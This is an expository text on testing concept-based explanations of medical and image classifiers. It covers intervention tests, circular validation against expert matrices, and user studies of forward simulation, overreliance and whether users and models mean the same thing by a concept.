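Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, built XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model for chest X-rays. Its explanation for each X-ray is the two concepts with the highest predicted scores. A radiologist reviewed the explanations for 60 X-rays and judged them fully clinically relevant for all 20 healthy patients and most of the 40 with cancer.

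These ratings are encouraging evidence that the model finds relevant things in the X-rays. But the score measures whether a concept seems to be present, and a separate decision tree turns the concepts into a diagnosis. The tree could ignore one of the two concepts, and the explanation would look the same. An analyst could easily test this with an intervention, by changing one concept's score and running the tree again.

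In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

This figure could be too low as a measure of what the models use, because exam questions often contain several clues that can replace each other. It could also be too high, because the models didn't always give the same answer when the researchers repeated a question. Their average consistency over ten repetitions ranged from 73% to 96%, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

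Chance could also help explain the surprising result that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%). When a model is uncertain, its answer is more likely to be wrong and also more likely to change by chance. Removing an irrelevant detail from each question would show how many changes to expect by chance.

Before concluding that a model ignores an accepted concept, the analyst should remove the concept together with its likely substitutes and check that the test had enough inputs to detect a meaningful effect. If there is still no effect, the analyst should drop the concept from the list. The model may also be faulty, since it could be ignoring evidence that specialists consider essential.

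### The ink mark

In the skin-lesion example, the method ranked "ink mark" first and the dermatologists ranked it sixth. Editing the images shows whether the classifier or the explanation method is at fault. Adding ink had the largest effect of the concepts tested. If a skin-coloured placebo dot had almost no effect, the ranking is right about the ink and the fault lies in the classifier. If ink had hardly changed the output, the explanation method would probably be at fault. For example, its CAV might represent purple areas in general, including those in the lesions themselves.

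The irregular pigment network and asymmetry are confirmed and accepted. The dermatologists ranked the blue-white veil second, but it is only plausible so far because nobody has edited it.

The dermatologists have good reason to reject ink as evidence. Someone draws the mark because a lesion already looks suspicious, so a classifier that uses it partly repeats an earlier opinion. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports a study in which surgical skin markings raised a network's melanoma scores for benign moles and increased its false positive rate.

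The developers need to change the training data. They could remove the marks, or make them equally common on benign and malignant lesions, then retrain the classifier and repeat the edits. Choosing another explanation method because it ranks ink lower would be a mistake. Deleting "ink mark" from both lists would improve the agreement but leave the classifier unchanged. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites researchers who consider it unethical to optimise an explanation to hide undesirable attributes.

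### One doctor and a diabetic retinopathy model

Kim and colleagues used TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for this grade scored high and an irrelevant concept scored low. But for grade 1, "HMA", a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, also scored fairly high. The model often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. A doctor who saw these results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

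One doctor's opinion reasonably supports the claim that HMA is out of place at grade 1, because it rests on established grading criteria and on data in which HMA was more common at grade 2. The opinion doesn't show that the model uses HMA, let alone that HMA causes the wrong grades.

The TCAV score doesn't show this either. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that adding HMA would raise the model's grade 1 score on most of the images. Whether this leads to overgrading depends on how the grade 2 score changes. Suppose a little more HMA raises the grade 1 score by 0.3 and the grade 2 score by 0.9. The model then moves towards grade 2, as the doctor would fear. If the two increases are swapped, it moves towards grade 1. The TCAV score for grade 1 could be the same in both cases.

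A better test would measure the effect of HMA on the gap between the two scores. The analyst could also take mild cases that the model graded as 2, edit out anything resembling HMA and see whether the grade falls. Several doctors should then judge how much HMA should count towards the grade, preferably before seeing the model's scores. Until this is done, the case offers a promising explanation of an error, but retraining the model to ignore HMA at grade 1 would be premature.

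### XpertCausal and circular validation

Agreement with experts means little if the experts' answers went into the model, as they did with XpertCausal. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) presents this successor to XpertXAI, which has 11 concepts, such as "opacities", and six possible labels, such as "pneumonia". A radiologist filled in a matrix that rates the association between each concept and each label as strong, weak or absent.

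The model uses these associations to calculate how likely each finding is, given the diseases a patient has:

$$P(c_k=1\mid y)=1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

Here $\eta_{jk}$ is the weight between disease $j$ and concept $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the probability that the concept appears for some other reason. For example, if opacities have a weight of 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for cardiac failure, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a patient with both diseases has opacities with probability $1-0.9\times 0.7\times 0.8$, or about 0.50. The model applies Bayes' rule to infer the probable diseases from the concepts in an X-ray.

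The radiologist's matrix supplied the starting weights. Training could change them, but a pair without an association had to keep a weight of zero. Rafferty and colleagues then compared the trained weights with the same matrix. They also trained an unconstrained version, which started from uniform weights and learned all of them from the data:

| Radiologist's association | Mean weight in XpertCausal | Mean weight in the unconstrained version |
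|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The paper correctly concludes that XpertCausal reflects the radiologist's structure more closely, but the design largely ensured this. The zero would have matched just as perfectly if someone had filled in the matrix at random. The gap between strong and weak associations is slightly more informative because training could have narrowed it, but it also started from the radiologist's values.

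The unconstrained version provides more interesting evidence because its average weights follow the radiologist's order even though it never received the matrix. This agreement still isn't fully independent, because the concepts and the disease labels both came from the same X-ray reports, through lists of phrases that a radiologist had compiled. The version also learned some associations that the paper describes as implausible, such as a weight of 0.46 between "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "unremarkable". One possible reason is that the same report can describe a pneumothorax and an unremarkable heart.

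XpertCausal's predictions are better evidence for the matrix, because the constraint could have made them worse. Its average AUROC over the six labels was 0.797, against 0.763 for the unconstrained version, 0.736 for XpertXAI and 0.683 for an ordinary network without concepts. The paper gives no intervals for these figures, and the labels come from the reports, but the matrix seems to have helped.

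Rafferty and colleagues also checked how many of the concepts in each report were among the model's most important ones. XpertCausal did best for short lists, while the unconstrained version was slightly ahead for lists of five. This result could also have turned out differently, so it is more informative than the comparison of weights. But a report records which findings are present, not which ones influenced the model, so a program that listed every visible finding without making a diagnosis could do very well on this test.

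The paper acknowledges that a single radiologist designed both the concepts and the matrix. It argues that this problem is partly reduced because the concepts are standard findings in clinical reports and one radiologist usually reads an X-ray alone. The first point is reasonable. The second explains why one opinion is normal in a clinic, but it doesn't show that another radiologist would fill in the matrix the same way. Asking several radiologists should be feasible, since the one for XpertXAI needed only about 20 minutes to list the concepts for six labels. One group could then supply the constraints and another the standard for comparison.

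A circular test can be useful, but only as a check that the method works. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They deliberately defined one concept by the injury itself and confirmed that it had a positive influence on the prediction. This test could have revealed a fault in the method, but its result is not evidence about any other concept.

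### Adjusting the examples until the right answer appears

Expert opinion can also influence a ranking less openly. Mincu and colleagues warn that a user may keep changing how they build a CAV until the expected concept appears. For example, with three ways of choosing the examples' time points, three layers and four sets of patients, an analyst has 36 versions to try. As with testing many concepts at once, each extra attempt raises the chance of a false positive.

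The bias comes from using the dermatologists' opinion to decide when to stop collecting pictures. If "blue-white veil" scores low, the analyst suspects the pictures and collects better ones, but would have accepted the same pictures if the concept had scored high. After a few rounds of this, the ranking agrees with the dermatologists.

Readers may be too quick to conclude from a non-significant result that a model ignores a concept they don't want it to use. Mincu and colleagues tried several ways of building a CAV for the patient's sex, and none was significant. They did not rule out that the model uses sex, because the groups of patients may have been too mixed or the time window badly chosen.

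An analyst can have good reason to replace a concept's examples, such as when the classifier does no better than guessing or when people who name the examples without being told the concept describe something else. Both problems can be found without looking at the importance score, so the analyst should finalise the examples, the layer and the settings before computing any scores, and report every version tried after that. If an expected concept gets a second attempt, unexpected ones such as "ink mark" should get one too.

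### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

Experts can be wrong or miss things, and a model trained on thousands of cases may find a real signal that nobody has described. If interventions confirm that the model uses a concept experts reject, the concept could be a discovery. Treating the experts' list as final would rule out such discoveries. But the model's accuracy is not enough reason to trust the concept, because an accurate model can still rely on shortcuts.

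To show whether a cue is a real sign of disease, a test has to break any link between cue and diagnosis that comes from how people collected the data, while leaving a biological link in place. Removing the cue from the images isn't enough, because accuracy will fall whether the link is biological or not. Ink would fail the test at a clinic that marks every lesion before photographing it, because the benign lesions there have ink too and the classifier should produce many false alarms. If the classifier instead relied on an unfamiliar texture in the surrounding skin that was a real sign of melanoma, the texture should still predict the biopsy result at a clinic with different cameras, staff and procedures.

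A cue can be partly legitimate. Akter and colleagues note that earlier work could predict the tumour type in their dataset from information outside the tumour, including cues related to anatomy and image selection. Anatomy may be real evidence, because some tumours grow in characteristic places, but image selection isn't and would probably differ at another hospital.

Lazard and colleagues tested their explanations of tissue-slide classifiers on a second collection of slides, again scoring them against reference descriptions. For two types of lung cancer, one score stayed at 0.52 and the other rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Scores fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a breast cancer task and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a colorectal cancer task. These drops are a reason for caution but don't prove that the classifiers used shortcuts. The second collection had only 261 breast and 73 colorectal slides, compared with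 1,343 for lung cancer, and may not have contained all the features in the reference descriptions.

The same team also generated explanations for 26 tasks in which the visible signs are largely unknown, such as recognising head and neck tumours caused by the human papillomavirus. The classifier for these tumours had an AUROC of 0.835. Its explanation included dark, tightly packed cells and many immune cells, which broadly matches the findings of two other studies. It also included some more specific features that neither study had established.

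Lazard and colleagues regard all of these as hypotheses until somebody validates them without the model. They suggest that experts grade the proposed features in new patients, so that researchers can test whether the grades are associated with the diagnosis. The experts should not know the diagnosis while grading. A feature that passes this test in several hospitals is a good candidate for the specialists' own list, even if they had rejected it before.

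## Showing the ranking to users and testing what they learn

Even if interventions have confirmed that a melanoma classifier reacts to ink marks, a doctor who has seen "ink mark" at the top of a ranking may be unable to predict when the classifier will go wrong. The analyst can test whether doctors can predict this, which depends partly on how the analyst presents the ranking.

### Choices in presentation

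Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a 37-concept explanation for a photograph that a classifier labelled "bedroom". The largest weights are +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa. Without the signs, a coffee table would look like the second-best evidence for a bedroom. The signs are also easy to misread. The −1.5 means that a coffee table would lower the bedroom score, whether or not the photograph shows one. The list should state separately whether each concept is in the picture and whether it raises or lowers the score.

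Showing only the order would hide that "bed" has almost three times the weight of the next concept, while the next three are nearly equal. Exact scores show this, but few readers will know what a weight of 4.2 means. A good compromise is to use a few levels, such as "strong", "moderate" and "weak". Poché and colleagues used four levels when they described concepts to language models, and left out concepts with a normalised importance below 0.05. Levels can also show uncertainty, since tied concepts can share a level and those that change direction between layers can go into a separate group marked "unclear".

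Names alone can mislead, so each concept name needs a few example pictures beside it, including some weak examples. Marking the relevant part of each picture also helps. *ConEx*, for example, combines a concept's name with a map of where it appears. In a user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed concepts from an image classifier as sets of ten pictures, with or without highlighting of the pixels that activated the concept. For simple patterns from an early layer, highlighting raised the average clarity rating by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The rating for one concept, upward curves, rose by 2.5 points. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Some of them will have scored low by chance and would have scored higher with a second group of raters even without highlighting.

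### How many concepts to show

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested lists of different lengths with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example pictures for each class instead. Each participant worked through ten photographs. Those who saw concepts marked each concept as present or absent in the photograph, while the interface added up the weights for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

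| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts in the photograph that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model outputs predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row uses the scene with the highest total after a participant marked the concepts. Anyone who marked them all correctly would have scored 100%, because the researchers chose photographs for which the explanation gave the model's answer. Participants took longer and missed more concepts with longer lists, but their predictions hardly changed. The advantage over example pictures is also small, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

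The researchers recommend limiting explanations to 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on a second task, in which participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and chose the length they preferred. In this task, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. That leaves 12% for the shortest option, 4 concepts, so almost three quarters chose 16 or fewer.

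This is an early result, and 32 was the longest list tested in the first task, so it doesn't establish a limit on how many concepts people can understand. Checking every concept is also more work than reading a ranking from the top. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that developers looking for faults may accept a longer list than the public. Poché and colleagues later varied the number of concepts from 3 to 500 and often got the best results with a very high number. But they showed their simulated users only the most important ones, so a method can extract hundreds of concepts without the reader having to see them all.

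Showing five to ten concepts, with the rest available on request, seems reasonable for a first version. The analyst can then test whether a longer list helps.

### Forward simulation step by step

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, has four basic steps:

1. **Form two groups at random.** One will see the ranking and the other, the control group, won't. Tell both that they have to predict what the model will answer, even if it is wrong, and check with a short quiz that they have understood this.
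2. **Train both groups on the same cases.** Everyone sees the inputs and the model's outputs. Only the first group also sees the ranking.
3. **Test both groups on new inputs.** Nobody sees the outputs or explanations for these inputs.
4. **Compare the groups' accuracy.** Do this separately for inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

An explanation shown with a test input could reveal the output. If it lists "pointed ears" and "grey fur" as counting towards "wolf", a participant can answer "wolf" without having learned anything about the model. Participants in the concept-count study above could see the explanations while predicting, so that study was not forward simulation. A ranking for the whole class doesn't reveal the answer for a particular picture, so the analyst could leave it visible to test whether people can use it, or remove it to test whether they remember it.

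Both the training and the test cases need to include errors by the model. Otherwise, people who know the subject can score well simply by giving the right answer.

In a constructed example, doctors predict the outputs of two melanoma classifiers on 20 images each. The second classifier relies heavily on ink marks:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images the classifier gets right | 18 | 12 |
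| Outputs the control group predicts | 17 (85%) | 12 (60%) |
| Outputs the group with the ranking predicts | 17 (85%) | 16 (80%) |
| Gain | 0 points | 20 points |

The doctors learned nothing from the ranking for classifier 1 that they couldn't learn from the outputs alone, although its raw score was higher, at 85% against 80%. A doctor who ignored the classifier and diagnosed every lesion correctly would have predicted 90% of its outputs.

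The ranking for classifier 2 was useful because it helped users predict the classifier's errors. Suppose the control group predicted 11 of the 12 correct outputs and only 1 of the 8 errors, while the group with the ranking predicted 10 of the correct outputs and 6 of the errors. The second group had learned when the ink would cause an error. They also expected two errors that didn't happen, which can't be seen from the total number of correct predictions alone.

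### A forward simulation with 465 people

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a method that connects a classifier's internal features with parts of an image. The method blurs regions until a feature that was important to the prediction switches off, then draws a box around them. One group saw these boxes, and two others saw boxes showing concepts from older methods, CRAFT and ACE (which groups similar image segments into concepts). A fourth group saw heatmaps, and a fifth saw no explanations. The paper calls the heatmap group the "control", but the control group in the sense used here is the one without explanations, which the paper calls the "baseline".

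The researchers recruited 531 people online, of whom 465 passed the checks. Each person saw one type of explanation and one pair of animals. The three rounds had 5, 10 and 15 training images, and each round ended with seven test images without explanations. Participants could look back at the training images during the test. The last test image in each round was a repeat from training, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong.

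These are the average shares of outputs that participants predicted correctly over the three rounds:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Heatmap | 63% | 89% | 80% |
| ACE | 69% | 86% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 61% | 89% | 78% |
| VisionLogic | 85% | 98% | 84% |

The husky and wolf task tested whether people could detect a bias in the classifier. VisionLogic raised accuracy by 17 points compared with no explanation, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons ($p=0.03$). By the second round, its users correctly predicted 90% of the outputs, while people without explanations predicted 69%.

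For otters and beavers, the gain of 9 points was not significant ($p=0.16$), with only 18 people in the VisionLogic group and 22 in the group without explanations. The task also left little room for improvement. Geng and colleagues divide each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations, and VisionLogic's ratio of 1.10 is close to the maximum of about 1.12. On a task where people start at 50%, the maximum would be 2, so a ratio of 1.10 would be a much smaller share of the possible improvement.

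None of the explanations helped users understand the classifier's failures on the foxes. All four groups with explanations did slightly worse than the group without them, although the differences among the five groups were not significant ($p=0.06$).

VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT on the first two tasks, as the paper emphasises, but those two methods were at best hardly better than no explanation, so the comparison is weak evidence that VisionLogic helps people. The husky and wolf result is the best evidence that it does. That result also concerns boxes on individual images, so a ranked list would need a separate test with its own participants.

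### Replacing people with language models

A study with hundreds of people is expensive to repeat for every method and setting. *ConSim*, by Poché and colleagues, follows the same protocol but replaces the people with language models. The language model reads a description of the task, a general explanation of the classifier, and some texts with the classifier's outputs. It then predicts the outputs for new texts without explanations. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, the team ran 24,560 combinations of classifiers, datasets and explanations for about seven dollars.

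The study compared five ways of extracting concepts with two baselines, one without explanations and one that treated the classifier's individual units as concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below the baseline without explanations. Describing a concept by the five words that activated it most strongly was more helpful than using a label chosen from a list written by another language model.

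When the simulated user in the experiment saw the real class names, explanations made no measurable difference, apparently because the user could guess that a text about a surgeon belonged to the class "surgeon" and ignore the concepts. Once the researchers renamed the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, explanations clearly helped. People can take the same shortcut, so an analyst can hide the class names from human participants too.

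The evidence that such simulators' results match people's is weak. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced rankings of the methods similar to GPT-4o-mini's, with matrix factorisation first each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on one language model, but all three could differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models' results correlated highly with people's, but acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order. Unlike a person, a language model can use fifty concepts and their levels at once while it answers. Models stronger than these 2024 ones may be worse substitutes for people in this respect, because they could use explanations that people can't follow.

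A sensible use of simulators is to narrow many designs down to two or three, then test those on people. The human study should also include one design that the simulator rated badly. If people learn as much from that design as from the others, the simulator's ratings don't predict which designs help people learn.

### Why clear concepts can still have the wrong importance

Many user studies ask people how clear, trustworthy or satisfying an explanation is. These ratings are easy to collect and can help improve names and pictures, but they don't measure whether people understand the model.

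In a study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers rated how easily they could find a meaning in each concept. They found the concepts from the team's sparse autoencoders much clearer than individual units of a comparable network. The researchers then compared the ratings for concepts from a late layer with their own consistency score, which uses a second network to measure the similarity between the image parts that activate a concept. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

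This supports using the consistency score to predict which concepts people will find clear, but provides no evidence about importance, because the volunteers rated concepts without judging how much each one contributed to an output. Shuffling the contributions, so that "yellow" got the value for "wheel" and "wheel" got the value for "helmet", would leave every rating and correlation the same. The researchers rightly tested importance separately, by deleting concepts and measuring the drop in the class score.

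People may rate explanations they never received. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied human-machine teams and used a questionnaire to score the quality of explanations from 0 to 1. Participants who had seen only an accurate model's suggestions gave an average of 0.74, compared with 0.78 from those who had also seen its concepts. Some groups with concepts and further features also gave 0.74.

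Self-rated understanding is no more reliable. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants rated their understanding of an explanation method at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after using it. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done, and several said they had expected to do better. Even with explanations, participants had often failed to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they still said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate model. The accuracy gain they required averaged 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

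### Explanations that make wrong predictions convincing

Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 people each. Two of the methods, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a photograph with similar parts of training photographs. In one type of task, participants saw a photograph, a model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

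| Method | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. With GradCAM and ProtoTree, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, so these explanations did little to help them find errors.

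The researchers attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to see new evidence as support for what one already believes. This is plausible, but the studies had no comparison group that saw no explanations. The researchers argue that such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, because the class names were hidden. But its members might still have accepted 60% of predictions because they generally trust computers. The table is therefore good evidence that explanations failed to expose errors, but weaker evidence that they created the false belief.

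In a second task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to find the correct one. With GradCAM on bird photographs, they succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the model's own prediction was right. When it was wrong, which is when explanations are most needed, they succeeded in only 26.4%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers simplified some explanations for the study. ProtoTree's decision tree has 511 nodes, and pilot participants found its full explanations overwhelming, so people in the study had to make only the last two decisions. They might have done worse with the full version. None of these results apply directly to concept rankings, but the analyst can use the same task with a ranked list and add a group that sees only the predictions.

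The team that introduced TCAV tested more directly whether people can tell which concept matters. They used the classifiers trained on pictures with written captions, for which they knew roughly whether the image or the caption mattered more. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps for one classifier and rated how important the image and the caption were on a ten-point scale. The workers also rated their confidence.

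Workers identified the more important concept from the heatmaps in 52% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They were highly confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones, so they couldn't tell when the heatmaps had misled them. The two heatmap methods also never both succeeded in the same condition.

No group of workers saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have understood them better than the heatmaps. A fair comparison would give one group the heatmaps and another the two-item concept ranking, and ask both the same questions.

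### From understanding to decisions

Users of a model usually have to decide whether to follow its advice, and an explanation can make them follow it too often, which is called overreliance. Average accuracy can hide this problem. In a hypothetical example, doctors use a model to choose between two possible diagnoses. Without explanations, they follow 80% of the model's right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones.

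| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 76% | 80% |
| Doctors' accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time | 72% | 70% |

The explanations made the doctors more willing to follow advice, good or bad. This looks like an improvement with the better model but does harm with the worse one. The analyst should therefore report separately how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. A useful explanation raises the first rate, lowers the second, or does both.

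Furby and colleagues studied how people make decisions with concept bottleneck models. Some participants could move sliders to change the predicted concepts and see how the output changed. In the larger of the two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. A model suggested moves from the second game on. Its two versions were 98.9% and 81.3% accurate on test data.

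| | Agreement with the model | Share of best moves |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, suggestions only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, suggestions and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, suggestions only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, suggestions and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

The concepts in this study were facts such as the sum of the player's cards. Showing them raised both agreement with the model ($p=0.036$) and the quality of the moves ($p=0.042$). The evidence is fairly weak, because the tests were one-tailed and weren't corrected for the study's many comparisons. Two-tailed tests would put both p-values above 0.05. But greater reliance on the model didn't come with worse play.

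The sliders did not significantly improve the moves, and fewer than half of the people who had them used them (23 of 52). People agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves where they used the sliders and 77.1% of moves where they didn't. But the study counted agreement with any suggestion the model had displayed, including those that appeared after a slider moved, so each change gave another chance to match. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was about the same with and without slider use, at 76.7% and 77.1%.

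In the smaller study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of these images. All the doctors could see and change its concepts, and half of them also had heatmaps. Their diagnoses were correct in 78.3% of cases.

The doctors used the sliders in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. In the other 88 they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, well above its overall accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that the doctors trusted the model too much when they left the sliders alone. They may be right, but the figures aren't enough to show it, because the doctors chose when to use the sliders and may have done so mainly when a prediction looked wrong. If the model was right in only 12 of those 32 cases, it was right in 72 of the other 88, or 81.8%, which is the same as the rate at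 which the doctors agreed with it.

Even agreement on wrong predictions wouldn't prove that the model had influenced the doctors, since both may misread the same images. To measure overreliance, the study would have needed one group of doctors who diagnosed the same images without the model and another who saw its predictions but not its concepts. Comparison with the first group would show how far the predictions changed the doctors' diagnoses, and comparison with the second would show how much the concepts added.

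## Establishing that user and model mean the same thing by a concept

A doctor who reads "hair" in a concept ranking will probably take it to mean hair. If the method's "hair" concept also covers bald scalps, the doctor will predict the model's outputs wrongly, even if the ranking is faithful and the doctor reads it carefully. People have the same problem in conversation, and they deal with it by checking what the other person means as they talk.

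### How people check that they understand each other

Two people have common ground on something when they both understand it and have checked that they both do. Establishing common ground is called grounding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides it into two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the words. Barbara asks "have a car?" and Alan says "yeah". He has no positive evidence that she understood the question until she starts to answer "no".

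The two continue until their understanding is good enough for the purpose at hand. Brennan points out in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that someone arranging to meet a friend at a restaurant needs less evidence of understanding if they will be at the bar anyway. Similarly, a developer looking for possible shortcuts can work with a rough idea of "hair" because they will look at the pictures next, but a doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis needs a more exact understanding of a concept.

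A user's nod or remark that a ranked list is sensible doesn't show which pictures they would count as hair. A fixed explanation method such as TCAV can't detect a misunderstanding, because its calculation doesn't use the user's responses and returns the same scores whether or not the user has understood them. The analyst, or software built around the method, has to collect evidence of what the user means by a concept and act on it.

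### Sorting examples before discussing ranks

The best evidence of what a user means by a concept is how they apply it to new examples. The analyst can collect this evidence in six steps:

1. **Present the concept without its rank.** Show the name, a short definition and a few example pictures. As with the expert rankings, seeing the model's order first could sway the answers.
2. **Ask the user to sort new pictures** into "present", "absent" and "unsure". Include borderline cases as well as obvious ones. Pictures that strongly activate the concept but don't seem to fit its name are good candidates.
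3. **Compare the sorting with the model's activations.** Decide beforehand when the concept counts as active. For a CAV this could be the boundary of its linear classifier, and for a sparse autoencoder feature any value above zero.
4. **Show the user the mismatches** side by side and ask what they have in common.
5. **Rename, split or redefine the concept.** A new name is enough if the method has found one clear property and mislabelled it. If it has mixed two properties, split them. If the analysis needs the user's own meaning, for example for an expert reference ranking, collect new examples that fit it.
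6. **Repeat with fresh pictures** until agreement reaches a level chosen in advance. Then recompute the rank of every concept that has changed, and only now discuss the ranking.

Unlike the earlier name tests, which find names that mislead people in general, this procedure checks the people who will use the ranking.

Suppose a feature named "hair" ranks second among the concepts that lower a melanoma classifier's score. A dermatologist sorts 40 pictures:

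| Pictures | Dermatologist says "hair" | Feature is active | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scalps with hair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 hairless arms and backs | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 bald scalps | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 hairy forearms | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Agreement is 100% on the first 20 pictures, which are the typical cases, but 73% over all 40. The problem might have gone unnoticed in a random sample, because if only 2% of the pictures were bald scalps, they would lower agreement by less than two percentage points.

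The dermatologist looks at the mismatches and suggests "scalp" as a better name for the feature. But the feature is also active on eight of the hairy forearms, so the analyst calls it "hair or scalp". To find out which of the two affects the classifier's output, the analyst trains two CAVs. One contrasts hairy with hairless skin on the same parts of the body, and the other contrasts bald scalps with hairless skin elsewhere. Suppose "scalp" then ranks second and "hair" ninth. The original list would have led the dermatologist to expect a hairy forearm to lower the melanoma score and a bald scalp to make no difference, which is roughly the opposite of what the new ranking suggests. Any discussion of whether hair is proper evidence would also have been about the wrong concept.

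### Letting users name or define the concepts

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) left all the naming to users. They attached a small network to a bird classifier to reduce its 4,096 internal features to five per species, with almost no change in accuracy. For each photograph, their interface showed heatmaps of the features that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species. Five annotators grouped these heatmaps and named the groups, and could leave out any they couldn't make sense of.

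For most species, the annotators left out about 20% to 40% of the heatmaps and largely agreed on which ones. When the researchers paired each group from one annotator with at most one group from another, the pairs covered 78% of the heatmaps that both had named. This rose to 91% when one group could match several, so that one person's "wing" could cover another's "open wing" and "body". But the names of the paired groups were equivalent for only 57% of the shared heatmaps. People often group the same pictures together but name them differently, which is a good reason to compare examples rather than names.

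The figures somewhat overstate agreement. The researchers chose the pairing that gave the highest agreement, and an annotator who put everything into one group would have scored 100% on the more lenient measure. People can also agree with each other without agreeing with the model. An annotator's most common concept for a feature covered only about half of that feature's named heatmaps, so many features mixed several human concepts, as "hair" does in the example.

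Other systems start from the user's concepts. *HuTCH*, by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, describes one built to teach volunteers to tell bees from wasps. An expert marked regions with and without hair in 200 pictures of bees, and regions with and without a narrow "pinch-waist" in 200 pictures of wasps. The researchers trained a CAV for each concept and used it to highlight the best-matching part of new pictures. They then compared these highlights with an expert's, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. At its best setting, the method scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary heatmap.

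An overlap of 0.31 leaves many mismatches that the expert could use to correct the concept, but the system has no step for doing so. It also looks for hair whenever the classifier answers "bee", so the highlight shows where the hair is but doesn't show that hair influenced the answer. The study didn't test whether learners benefit.

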